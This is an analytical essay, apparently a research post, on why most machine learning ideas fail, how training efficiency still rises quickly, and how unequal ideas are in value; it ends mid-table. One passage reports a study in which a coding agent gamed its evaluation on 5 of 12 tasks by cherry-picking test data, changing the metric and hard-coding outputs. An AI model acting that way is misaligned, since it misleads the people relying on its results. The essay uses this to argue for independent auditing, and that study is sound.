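The low share of machine learning ideas that work has two common explanations. One is that research rewards people for announcing new methods that beat existing ones, so they neglect baselines and leave failures unpublished. The other is that good ideas are hard to find because researchers have already spent years improving the baselines. Both are probably right, but incentives can explain why so many published gains vanish in re-tests, while rarity better explains why most of the ideas that people and agents try don't work.

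### What each explanation predicts

A researcher who needs a positive result has a reason to tune the new method more than the old one, which makes bad ideas more likely to look like improvements. The formula for real successes implies that most published gains can then be false even if the ideas are no worse. A poor record in re-tests is therefore weak evidence that good ideas are rare.

Incentives could also lower the base rate by changing what people try. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) write in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that peer reviewers favor technical novelty, whereas many real advances come from cleaning data, tuning, or applying existing methods to new tasks. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues argue in *Position* that when benchmarks dominate the selection of ideas, those that don't suit a benchmark don't survive. If they are right, researchers may be trying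 the wrong kinds of ideas.

One explanation is that good ideas are rare because baselines are mature and improvements overlap. For example, three methods might all speed up training by reducing the same noise. Each works against an old baseline, but once the baseline includes one of them, the other two have little noise left to remove and appear to fail. This overlap would also help explain why combined gains can be smaller than the product of the separate gains.

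If incentives are the main cause, success rates should be much higher where nobody needs to publish. If the main cause is that good ideas are rare, success rates should be low there too, and lowest for attempts to improve the baselines that people have worked on most.

### How much do incentives distort published results?

Complaints about incentives became common around 2018. *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (Lin, 2018) quotes Sculley and colleagues on a "research and publication culture that emphasizes wins". Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that the field's rapid growth had worsened the problem by leaving too few experienced reviewers, though they called this speculation.

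The most detailed count comes from physics research on partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as the speed of a fluid vary over space and time. Standard programs solve these equations approximately, often on a grid, and a coarser grid gives a faster but less accurate answer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to solve them faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched for every article that compared the speed of such a network with that of a standard solver on fluid-related equations. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed that the network was faster and 4 that it was slower.

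They judged the 76 claimed wins by two rules. The comparison had to be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard solver had to be an efficient one for that equation. Sixty of the 76 (79 per cent) broke at least one rule, 14 seemed fair, and two were doubtful. The fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver won seven. In the most cited article, the network had been up to 1,000 times faster than a solver on a 64 by 64 grid. Against a different standard method on a 7 by 7 grid, the network was 7 times faster. That speedup is still useful, so a weak baseline does not prove that the idea is worthless.

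Bad incentives only partly explain these baselines. Twenty-five of the 60 unfair comparisons used an inefficient solver, and McGreivy and Hakim attribute this largely to a lack of expertise. Even specialists find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest on a given equation. The other 35 broke only the first rule, typically by comparing a fast, less accurate network with a slower, highly accurate solver. Avoiding this mistake takes much less specialist knowledge, and McGreivy and Hakim think bias towards positive results played a larger part in it.

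They also checked whether negative results were going unreported. In a random sample of articles on machine learning for these equations, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of those, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. This share of positive results is unusually high for any science.

McGreivy and Hakim's other test is less convincing than it looks, because it compares two groups of articles that were selected differently. They compared the 76 articles claiming to beat standard methods with 60 about physics-informed neural networks, a kind of learned solver known to be slower than standard methods. Of the 76, 61 mentioned relative speed or compute use in the abstract, against only 5 of the 60. But they chose the 76 because those articles reported such a comparison, and didn't require one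 of the 60. Only 7 of the 60 made the comparison anywhere, and 5 of those 7 put it in the abstract, close to the rate among the 76. The test would be fairer if it also counted the articles on other learned solvers that never mentioned speed.

Most proposed reforms would make failures publishable. McGreivy and Hakim recommend registered reports, in which reviewers judge the planned experiment and the journal promises to publish any result. In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that machine learning conferences create a track for refutations and critiques. The best evidence that registered reports change what gets published comes from psychology. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 96 per cent of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, against 44 per cent of registered reports. Some of the difference may arise because researchers choose registered reports for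 riskier hypotheses.

Stricter standards can also delay important results. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of the 2012 paper that made neural networks dominant in image recognition. It introduced several techniques without ablations, and some later proved unnecessary. But they argue that waiting for ablations was probably not worthwhile, because the result was so important and the experiments took so much computation.

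### Success rates without publication pressure

Companies that run websites test many of their ideas with controlled experiments. They randomly assign visitors to see either the new version or the current one over the same period, then compare a measure such as clicks or revenue. Publication doesn't depend on the result, and the baseline is the actual product, so nobody can weaken it by tuning it badly. A team may still want its own feature to win, but a false win doesn't benefit the company.

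Most of these ideas also fail. In *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017), Ron Kohavi, who led experimentation at Microsoft, and Stefan Thomke report that about a third of experiments across Microsoft had positive results, a third had no clear effect and a third had negative results. At Google and at Microsoft's search engine Bing, only 10 to 20 per cent had positive results.

Correcting for chance changes these rates little. A change with no effect passes a conventional significance test as an improvement 2.5 per cent of the time. If the experiments detect 80 per cent of real improvements, the formula used earlier for agent logs implies that pass rates of 10 and 20 per cent correspond to about 10 and 23 per cent of changes being real improvements.

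This is fairly strong evidence that good ideas are rare, because these ideas came from skilled people who had good reasons to want accurate results. The lower rates at Google and Bing also fit the prediction about mature baselines, since both companies had already tested their search engines heavily. But changing a web page differs from changing a training method, so the percentages do not transfer directly to machine learning.

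Autoresearch loops are closer to the subject, and they kept between 0 and 11 per cent of the changes they tried, but they do not settle the question either. An agent can propose another small change in minutes, so it has little reason to hold back weak ideas, whereas an engineer who must spend weeks building a feature will usually drop the worst ideas first. The success rate could therefore be low for quick, incremental changes and much higher for ideas that people have thought about carefully.

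### Baselines that nobody had improved

Some published baselines leave plenty of room for improvement. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, in fields from astronomy to genomics. Each agent had 12 hours and eight powerful processors to improve the model, using only training and validation data. A separate agent measured the result on test data. The four agents raised scores by 4.4 to 10.4 per cent on average, and at least one beat the baseline on every benchmark.

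The claim about every benchmark has weaker support than the averages, because taking the best of four noisy scores favours the agents. On ATAT, an astronomy benchmark, the best gain was 1.5 per cent, while four runs of one agent gave gains from −0.3 to 0.9 per cent. But chance cannot explain the larger gains.

To find out how much of the improvement came from ordinary tuning, Zhong and colleagues repeated the experiment on six benchmarks with an agent that could change only the existing hyperparameters. This agent used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and had the same time and hardware.

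| Benchmark | Had the inventors tuned the baseline? | Average gain with any change allowed (%) | Gain from hyperparameters alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (changing objects in the sky) | Yes | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| DART-Eval (DNA activity) | No | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | No | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | Yes | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Yes | 45.9 | 4.3 |
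| PFDelta (electricity grids) | Yes | 47.9 | 4.6 |

Tuning recovered nearly half of the gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, the only two of the six benchmarks whose inventors had not tuned the baseline. On the three benchmarks with the largest gains, it recovered about a tenth, so under-tuning cannot explain most of the improvement there.

Most of the gains came from existing ideas. On one Mars-Bench task, the agent replaced the object detector with another well-known one, which raised the score from 16.5 to 30.4. On PFDelta, it added a version of the benchmark's own measure to the training objective, but found this approach in only two of four runs. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the agents relied mainly on standard engineering, such as larger models and different pretrained networks. In these fields, good ideas already existed, but nobody had tried them on the problem.

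Neglect is a third explanation, distinct from bad incentives and a scarcity of good ideas. Sixteen of the 20 benchmarks came from conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where the main contribution is usually the data, so researchers had less reason to perfect a model. ProteinGym fits this explanation. It has a public leaderboard, the agents started from its top-ranked method, and the best of them gained only 1.1 per cent.

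Zhong and colleagues also chose benchmarks that seemed to have room for improvement, so the results are weak evidence about heavily studied problems such as language-model pretraining. Some of the gains also came from runs that used more compute than the baseline. On a forest-carbon benchmark, one agent trained 14 models for a total of about 49 processor-hours, while the baseline took 4.5.

Success on every benchmark is possible even if only a small share of changes work, because each run tried many. If each change independently has a 3 per cent chance of working, a run with 100 changes has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works.

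### Progress that carried over to new data

Headline progress in image recognition held up on fresh data, though it should have disappeared if incentives had corrupted the whole literature. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard benchmarks, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could, and tested models from about a decade of research on them.

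Every model did worse on the new images. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the order of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one. The accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 model, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent, while that of the best model on the old test fell from 82.9 to 72.2, so its lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2.

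If researchers had merely adapted their models to the old test images, the later models should have lost more of their advantage. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They recovered almost exactly the original accuracies when they used only the easiest images they had collected.

This is good evidence that the field made real progress, but it does not show that most published ideas worked. Recht and colleagues tested finished models and did not retrain the older ones under equal tuning. A newer model could be better because it was larger or better tuned, even if the new component its inventors emphasised did nothing.

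### Why the answer matters for automated research

An automated researcher doesn't need publications or a career, so if incentives were the main problem, a lab could quickly improve its success rate by having agents tune every baseline properly and record every failure. If good ideas are rare, this would remove false successes but not produce more real ones. The lab would still have to test many ideas or get better at choosing among them.

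Automation removes the pressure to publish, but agents can have bad incentives too, because their instructions usually reward a higher score. Their results therefore still need an independent test. In a pilot study, Zhong and colleagues let an agent work directly with the original research code on 12 tasks, and it seriously gamed the evaluation on 5 of them. Among other things, it reported only a favourable part of the test set, changed the measure and wrote the final outputs directly into the code. In the main experiment, the agents had no access to the test data, and a separate agent audited every run and flagged no misconduct.

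The existing evidence cannot cleanly separate the two explanations because the settings differ in many other ways. A better experiment would test the same list of ideas on several versions of one training program, from an early version to the current best, with equal tuning each time. If many of the ideas improve on the early version but few improve on the latest, mature baselines and overlap are the main cause. If few improve on any version, good ideas were rare from the start.

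To measure the effect of incentives, an experiment would have to change them while keeping the kind of idea the same. A conference could accept a group of proposals, randomly assign half to guaranteed publication and half to ordinary review, and have an independent team re-test all the ideas, including those their authors abandoned. If incentives only distort reporting, the two groups would contain equal shares of working ideas, but claims from the guaranteed group would survive re-testing more often. To learn whether incentives also change what people try, the conference would have to assign researchers to the groups before they chose their ideas.

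## How can training efficiency rise quickly when most ideas fail?

Most estimates suggest that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard falls several-fold every year. This is surprising if only a few per cent of ideas improve on a well-tuned baseline. The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that better training methods improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have.

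Training efficiency can rise quickly despite a low success rate because the success rate counts every attempt, while efficiency depends only on the changes that developers keep, and the gains from those multiply. Part of the measured improvement also comes from a few older ideas that became more valuable as models grew.

### How researchers estimate the rate

Ho and colleagues collected results for about 231 language models and fitted one formula to all of them:

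L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

Here L is the loss, N_eff is the effective number of parameters and D_eff is the effective amount of training data. Each effective quantity is the real one multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date, so a newer model performs like an older one with more parameters and more data. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so efficiency grows at the sum of the two factors' growth rates. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that pace, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 20,000 in ten years.

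Ho and colleagues call their figure of 22,000 a naive extrapolation, and they found no gain of even 10,000 in their data. They also warn that some recent methods may do little for small models.

A simpler approach is to pick a level of capability, find the least compute that anyone had used to reach it by each date, and draw a line through those points. The estimated rate of progress can depend heavily on the level chosen. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60 per cent accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88 per cent. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute.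 Taken literally, that is an improvement of 5¹², or 244 million times, a year.

Two estimates from December 2025 are higher than the earlier one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score C for each model. They assumed that C = k log F + b, where F is training compute, k measures the benefit of extra compute and b measures the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models within a generation share methods. k averaged 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the compute needed to reach a given capability score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But k is uncertain, and using only Llama 2 gives a factor of 4, while using only Llama 3.1 gives 20.

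The second estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The team drew lines through models released from 2023 to 2025 and reported a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how one averages over levels of capability. At individual levels, the factor ranged from 2 to about 30,000. One of the steepest lines began with Grok 3, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly matched a week later with far less compute, although nobody had improved training methods that much in a week.

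MIRI's estimate measures catch-up, or how little compute later developers need to match a capability that somebody has already reached. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because followers can train on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. One commenter on the full version of the post, on the forum LessWrong, added that newer models are more likely to target the benchmarks and to use long reasoning, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

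| Estimate | What it covers | Annual fall in compute needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, mostly pretraining | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catch-up, overall judgement | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

All of these estimates could be too high. The first one's formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, and *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this can distort the result. In the historical records, more training data seems to lower the loss much less than it does in controlled experiments with a fixed method. If the formula understates the benefit of more data, it attributes too much of the improvement to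 better methods. Whitfill's first rough correction makes the estimated rate of progress about nine times slower, which would mean a halving time of more than six years. However, Epoch AI also lists a 2025 estimate by Whitfill and two colleagues of 3 times a year.

### Looking for the ideas behind the gain

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which ideas had produced the 22,000-fold gain. In their ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the rescaling layers in front of each processing block. AdamW gave a 1.67-fold gain over plain gradient descent. Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order, gave a 1.44-fold gain, and the gated unit SwiGLU gave a 1.17-fold gain. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

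Together, all the changes from the LSTM to the modern Transformer raised training efficiency 7.9 times, while multiplying their individual gains predicted 21.7 times. For four changes made to the Transformer after 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55 times and the measured gain was 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues call such gains sub-multiplicative and compare the problem to testing how much engines have improved by putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T did because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate the improvement.

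The size of this effect is uncertain. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, whereas the separate gains came from individual training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues also measured the combined change by comparing individual runs, they got 2.7, much closer to 3.55.

Even with published estimates for better data, better tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs, the total efficiency gain for small models was only about 76 times. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some gains grow with scale. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. After they subtracted an estimated minimum loss that no model can beat, the remaining loss fell with compute C as C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM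 therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain thus grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times with every tenfold increase in compute. This is consistent with their measurements, in which the gain rose from 7.9 times at an easier loss threshold to 29 times at a harder one.

The other scale-dependent gain came from a better balance between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27, where C is total compute. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the two should grow at about the same rate. Following the older advice sacrifices little efficiency at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested, but it sacrifices more for large models.

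Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the typical compute of notable models in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers multiplied efficiency by 352, the Chinchilla balance by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360 times. Since gains multiply, they used logarithms to calculate each idea's share. The two scale-dependent changes together gave a gain of 1,309 times, and log 1,309 is 88 per cent of log 3,360. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000. Better data, ideas missing from the list or errors in either estimate might explain the difference.

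The main weakness is the extrapolation. No model in these experiments had more than 29 million parameters, and as Epoch AI points out, the results cover about five orders of magnitude less compute than the conclusion. The total is therefore sensitive to small errors in the exponents. It could range from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the two exponents were up to 25 per cent smaller or larger, even with the curves fixed to the measured losses at the small end. The baseline may also have been too weak. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design, but took most of the LSTM's other settings from work by Melis and colleagues on much smaller datasets. They acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better with more thorough tuning.

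Epoch AI also objects that the study relied on published estimates for data and left out post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent ideas do. Distillation alone can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, a small copy of the language model BERT, kept 97 per cent of the original's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

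### Seventy-seven small steps

The NanoGPT speedrun tracks progress at a fixed scale. Contestants use eight processors, and the original model had 124 million parameters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. They cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31 times. On average, each record was only 4.6 per cent faster than the one before (31^(1/77) ≈ 1.046).

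Most of the speedup came from ideas that already existed. METR's researcher sorted the records with the help of an AI coding tool:

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from existing work with major changes | 3.0 times |
| Invented for the contest | 1.6 times |

Only one of the first 20 records, the Muon optimizer, was an invention, but a third of the later ones were. Records that METR classed as shallow or moderate, such as upgrading a library or changing a setting, account for about a 21-fold speedup out of the 31-fold total. Deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. One contestant got a 30 per cent speedup largely by switching to newly released software.

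The contest probably exaggerates the normal pace of research. It began with an old recipe that many known techniques could improve, and it measures training time, so it also rewards software that does the same calculations faster. METR cites two longer-term analyses, by Whitfill and by Gundlach, which both found that the number of calculations needed to match GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year since 2019.

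The contest's history doesn't include failed attempts. Karpathy's agent run had a success rate of roughly 3 per cent. At that rate, the contest's 36 contributors would have needed about 2,600 attempts, or about 70 each, to set their records. That seems plausible, but the history would look the same if they had made 300 attempts or 30,000.

### How a 3 per cent success rate can give fast progress

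Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas a year, one after another, and 3 per cent of them work. It discards the 970 failures, which used compute but leave the training program no worse. It keeps the 30 successes, and each speeds up training by 4.6 per cent, like the average speedrun record. After a year, training is 1.046³⁰, or about 3.9, times faster.

How much efficiency rises depends heavily on the size of each gain. The 20 changes in Karpathy's run saved about 0.6 per cent each, and 30 gains of that size would make training only 1.2 times faster. Tripling the speed would take about 190 of them, or more than 6,000 trials at the same base rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that AI companies often find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. Six improvements of 1.2 times are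 enough to triple efficiency, and finding them would take far fewer trials.

The order of testing also matters. In the example, the laboratory measures each idea against a program that already contains the earlier successes, so the 4.6 per cent is a gain on top of them. If it tested all 1,000 ideas against the January program and then combined the 30 winners, their gains would overlap. With as much overlap as Gundlach and colleagues found among the later Transformer changes, the combined gain would be a factor of between 1.4 and 2.9, depending on which of their two measurements is right.

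Progress will also slow if success becomes rarer as the program improves, as it did in some of the agent logs. If the second year produced 15 successes instead of 30, training efficiency would rise by a factor of 2.0 that year. The laboratory could make up the difference by running more trials or by adopting ideas that other groups have already tested. In the speedrun, imported ideas produced the largest share of the gain.

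### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Many trials and selective adoption can by themselves explain the progress on small models. A 1.65-fold gain in a year requires about 11 successes of 4.6 per cent each, or about 370 attempts if 3 per cent succeed. A field with thousands of researchers can easily make that many attempts, even if most of what they publish fails in re-tests.

The same rate of 1.65 times a year gives only about a 90-fold gain over nine years, far short of the 22,000-fold estimate. The 90-fold gain is close to the 76-fold total that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models. The rest of the 22,000-fold estimate must come from ideas that help large models much more, from better data, or from measurement errors.

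A few large ideas whose gains grow with scale are the best candidate explanation for much of the remaining improvement. Most ideas can still fail, because two such successes in a decade barely change the overall success rate. Ho and colleagues independently estimated the Transformer's gain at 7.2 times, but their confidence interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7 and their formula barely allows the gain to grow with scale. The Transformer was clearly a large improvement, but the estimate of several hundred times at 2023 scale depends on extrapolation, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) overstates the evidence for scale dependence by calling it conclusive. Some gains may also shrink with scale, as Wen and colleagues reported for optimizers.

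If gains grow with scale, the usual estimates count some of the effect of growing compute as progress in algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. Even if nobody had invented anything in those seven years, the usual method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the same mistake, in which the growing benefit of one old idea looks like a steady supply of new ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency advantage of modern mixture-of-experts models over LSTMs grows by 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2.

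This third explanation overlaps with the second. A developer who trains larger models saves compute by using a Transformer, so the gain is real. But it does not imply that researchers found many new ideas.

Scale dependence cannot explain MIRI's estimate of rapid catch-up, however, because later models in that estimate reach the same score with less compute, and an idea that works best at large scale should help less as compute falls. Distillation, better data, reasoning training and closer attention to benchmarks are more likely causes. Better data may matter a great deal in older comparisons too. Karpathy's program nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73, while GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold fall might combine a factor of 8 from data, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5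 from better learning methods and 2.5 from software optimisation. These factors are guesses, but they illustrate how costs can fall dramatically with only a modest contribution from the kind of idea counted in base rates.

An automated researcher could find small improvements faster by running more trials with the same compute. A laboratory would also need larger training runs to gain more from ideas like the Transformer, whose benefit grows with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) · T, where C is now capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, capability would not rise even if every idea the researcher tried improved the algorithms.

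## How unequal are ideas in value, and what does that mean for testing them?

The NanoGPT speedrun records reduced training time only slightly on average, but the reductions varied widely: one record cut it by almost a third, another by less than half a per cent. If one idea is worth more than all the others together, a laboratory that wrongly rejects it can lose more than it does from all its other mistakes combined, whereas it would lose little by rejecting a good idea if all good ideas were worth about the same.

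### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if a few very large values make up much of the total. The standard example is a power law, in which the probability of exceeding x is

P(X > x) = (x₀/x)^α

for any x above a minimum x₀. The tail exponent is α, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. With an exponent of 2, doubling x always cuts the probability of exceeding it to a quarter. A normal distribution thins out much faster. About 2.3 per cent of its values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, but only 0.003 per cent lie more than four above it.

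The exponent also determines how quickly the best of n ideas improves as n grows. On average, one idea in n has a value above x, where (x₀/x)^α = 1/n. Solving for x gives x₀ · n^(1/α), and the expected value of the best idea grows at about the same rate. With an exponent of 2, a laboratory must therefore test four times as many ideas to double the expected value of its best one.

| Distribution of value | Rise in the expected best from 16 to 32 ideas | Rise from 1,000 to 2,000 ideas | Share of total value in the top 1% of ideas |
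|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with a mean of zero | 17% | 6% | – |
| Power law, exponent 4 | 19% | 19% | 3% |
| Power law, exponent 3 | 26% | 26% | 5% |
| Power law, exponent 2 | 41% | 41% | 10% |
| Power law, exponent 1.15 | 82% | 83% | 55% |

### Fat tails in Bing's experiments

*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) works out what such tails mean for A/B tests, the controlled experiments that companies run on their websites. An earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (2018), analyses 1,466 tests on Microsoft's search engine Bing, which averaged about 19 million users each. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted.

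Most of the changes did almost nothing. The middle half of the results fell within a range 0.036 per cent wide, while the best change improved the measure by 1.525 per cent. No test had a standard error above 0.099 per cent on this measure, so the best result was at least 15 standard errors from zero, too far to be luck.

Azevedo and colleagues separated true effects from noise by assuming that the true effects followed a Student t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails, and that each test added normal noise. The best-fitting tail exponent was 1.15. The same group's overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), gives a later estimate of about 1.31 and cites evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay. According to *The inequality of A/B testing*, in the newsletter Marketing BS, another draft of the Bing study attributed 74.8 per cent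 of the gains to the top 2 per cent of ideas.

However, the exponent depended on the measure. The estimates were about 4 and 3.8 for two measures of long-run engagement, which Bing's engineers consider more important. These measures are so noisy that they provide little information about the true effects. For one of them, the typical standard error was as large as the standard deviation of the results.

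### How the tail affects the best size of a test

In the model, a company divides a fixed number of users among tests of many ideas. The average idea is slightly harmful, so the company rejects an idea unless its test gives enough evidence that it helps. A test on n users estimates an idea's true effect with a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the noise from a single user.

Suppose the company adopts only ideas that score at least five standard errors above zero. It will then catch nearly every idea whose true effect δ is more than seven standard errors, or 7σ/√n. Under a power law, the density of effects is proportional to δ^−(α+1), so the expected value of the ideas it catches is proportional to

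∫ δ · δ^−(α+1) dδ, from 7σ/√n to infinity, which is proportional to n^((α−1)/2)

If α is below 3, the power of n is below 1, and doubling the size of a test less than doubles its value. When α is 2, splitting the users of one small test between two ideas multiplies the total expected value by 2 · (1/2)^0.5, or 1.41. When α is 4, the same split multiplies it by 2 · (1/2)^1.5, or 0.71, so the company should run one larger test.

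Azevedo and colleagues prove a more careful version of this result. If the tail exponent is below 3, the company should test every idea, with small samples if users are scarce. Small tests are enough to find the biggest successes, which provide most of the value. If the exponent is above 3 and users are scarce, the company should run large tests on only some of the ideas, because a small test is too noisy to change the company's decision.

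For Bing's main measure, they estimate that a test on 1 million users would capture 75 per cent of the value of a test on 20 million. Testing 20 per cent more ideas with the same total number of users would raise the gains by about 18 per cent. Bing already had spare ideas to test. In some areas, roughly 20 per cent of developed ideas failed an offline check and never reached users, and a preliminary analysis suggested that the check predicted real test results poorly.

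Several assumptions carry this result:

- **Extra ideas are as good as the current ones.** *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) points out that average quality may fall when a company tests many more ideas.
- **Tests and adoption cost nothing except users.** *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) criticises the model for leaving out the cost of implementing ideas. Marketing BS quotes a later calculation that more, smaller tests would still pay at Bing if each experiment had a fixed cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.
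- **Gains add up.** The company can adopt every good idea, and one idea doesn't reduce the value of another.
- **A small test is noisy but not biased.** A test on a twentieth of the users has the same expected result as the full test.

The last two are doubtful in machine learning. Gains often overlap, as the ablations of the Transformer showed. An idea's true gain can also change with scale, so a training run with a twentieth of the compute is not like a test on a twentieth of the users. Running fewer random seeds at full scale is a closer equivalent, but it can't reduce the compute for a test much below that of a single run.

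### Do machine learning ideas have a heavy tail?

The speedrun history gives some idea of how unequal successful changes are. The contest's public repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*, lists 22 improvements from May 2024 to May 2025, after allowing for a change in the timing rules. The median improvement made training 8 per cent faster and the largest made it 47 per cent faster. The three largest account for 40 per cent of the total gain, measured by the logarithms of the speedups.

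That much inequality doesn't require a heavy tail. In an exponential distribution, which has a thinner tail than any power law, the three largest of 22 values make up 39 per cent of the total on average. If the logarithms of the speedup factors are exponentially distributed, the factors themselves follow a power law whose exponent is one divided by the average logarithm. The average here is 0.125, so the exponent is about 8, far above the dividing line of 3.

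Single changes look even more equal in value than whole records. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by 16 later changes. They range from 0.5 to 4 seconds, with a median of 1.5, and the largest is only a seventh of their total. Larger savings still happened occasionally, such as the 5.6 seconds reported in January 2026 in *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026), which came almost entirely from a new way of feeding pairs of neighbouring tokens into the model. By contrast, the record described in *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) saved 0.6 seconds after dozens of failed experiments.

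These numbers are weak evidence about ideas in general, partly because records don't match ideas one to one. The largest improvement combined four changes, while Muon contributed to three records, one for the optimizer itself and two for improvements to it. Together those three records made training 63 per cent faster, more than any single record did. Counting Muon as one idea would make the distribution more unequal.

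The baseline also changed during the contest, and the five largest improvements all came in the first half of the list. Pooling easy early gains with small later ones can make the tail look heavier than it was at any one time. Azevedo and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by studying only similar changes to Bing.

Including failed attempts wouldn't change the tail exponent, but it would make the overall distribution far more unequal. If 3 per cent of attempts succeed, those 3 per cent produce all the gains, even if every success is worth the same.

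The records are too few to rule out rare breakthroughs. If one successful idea in 100 were a breakthrough, a list of 22 successes would contain none about 80 per cent of the time. Even much larger samples may not reveal the shape of the tail. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed, has a finite third moment (the average of the cubed values), while a power law with an exponent of 3 or less has an infinite one. Yet *The Price of Isolation* (2026), a paper about another kind of A/B test, simulated a lognormal and a power law with an exponent of 3 and found similar curves.

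The best reason to expect a heavy tail in the value of machine learning ideas is the Transformer's estimated gain in large models, which is very large, though uncertain. The speedrun would miss the gain from such an idea because its scale is small and fixed.

### What a screening filter can lose

Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas. One is worth 50 units, nine are worth 1 unit each and the other 90 are worth nothing, so the total is 59. Before running any experiments, the laboratory screens the ideas with one of two filters. The cautious filter passes only the nine ordinary good ideas, and the bold filter passes only the unusual one worth 50 units.

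| | Cautious filter | Bold filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 99 | 91 |
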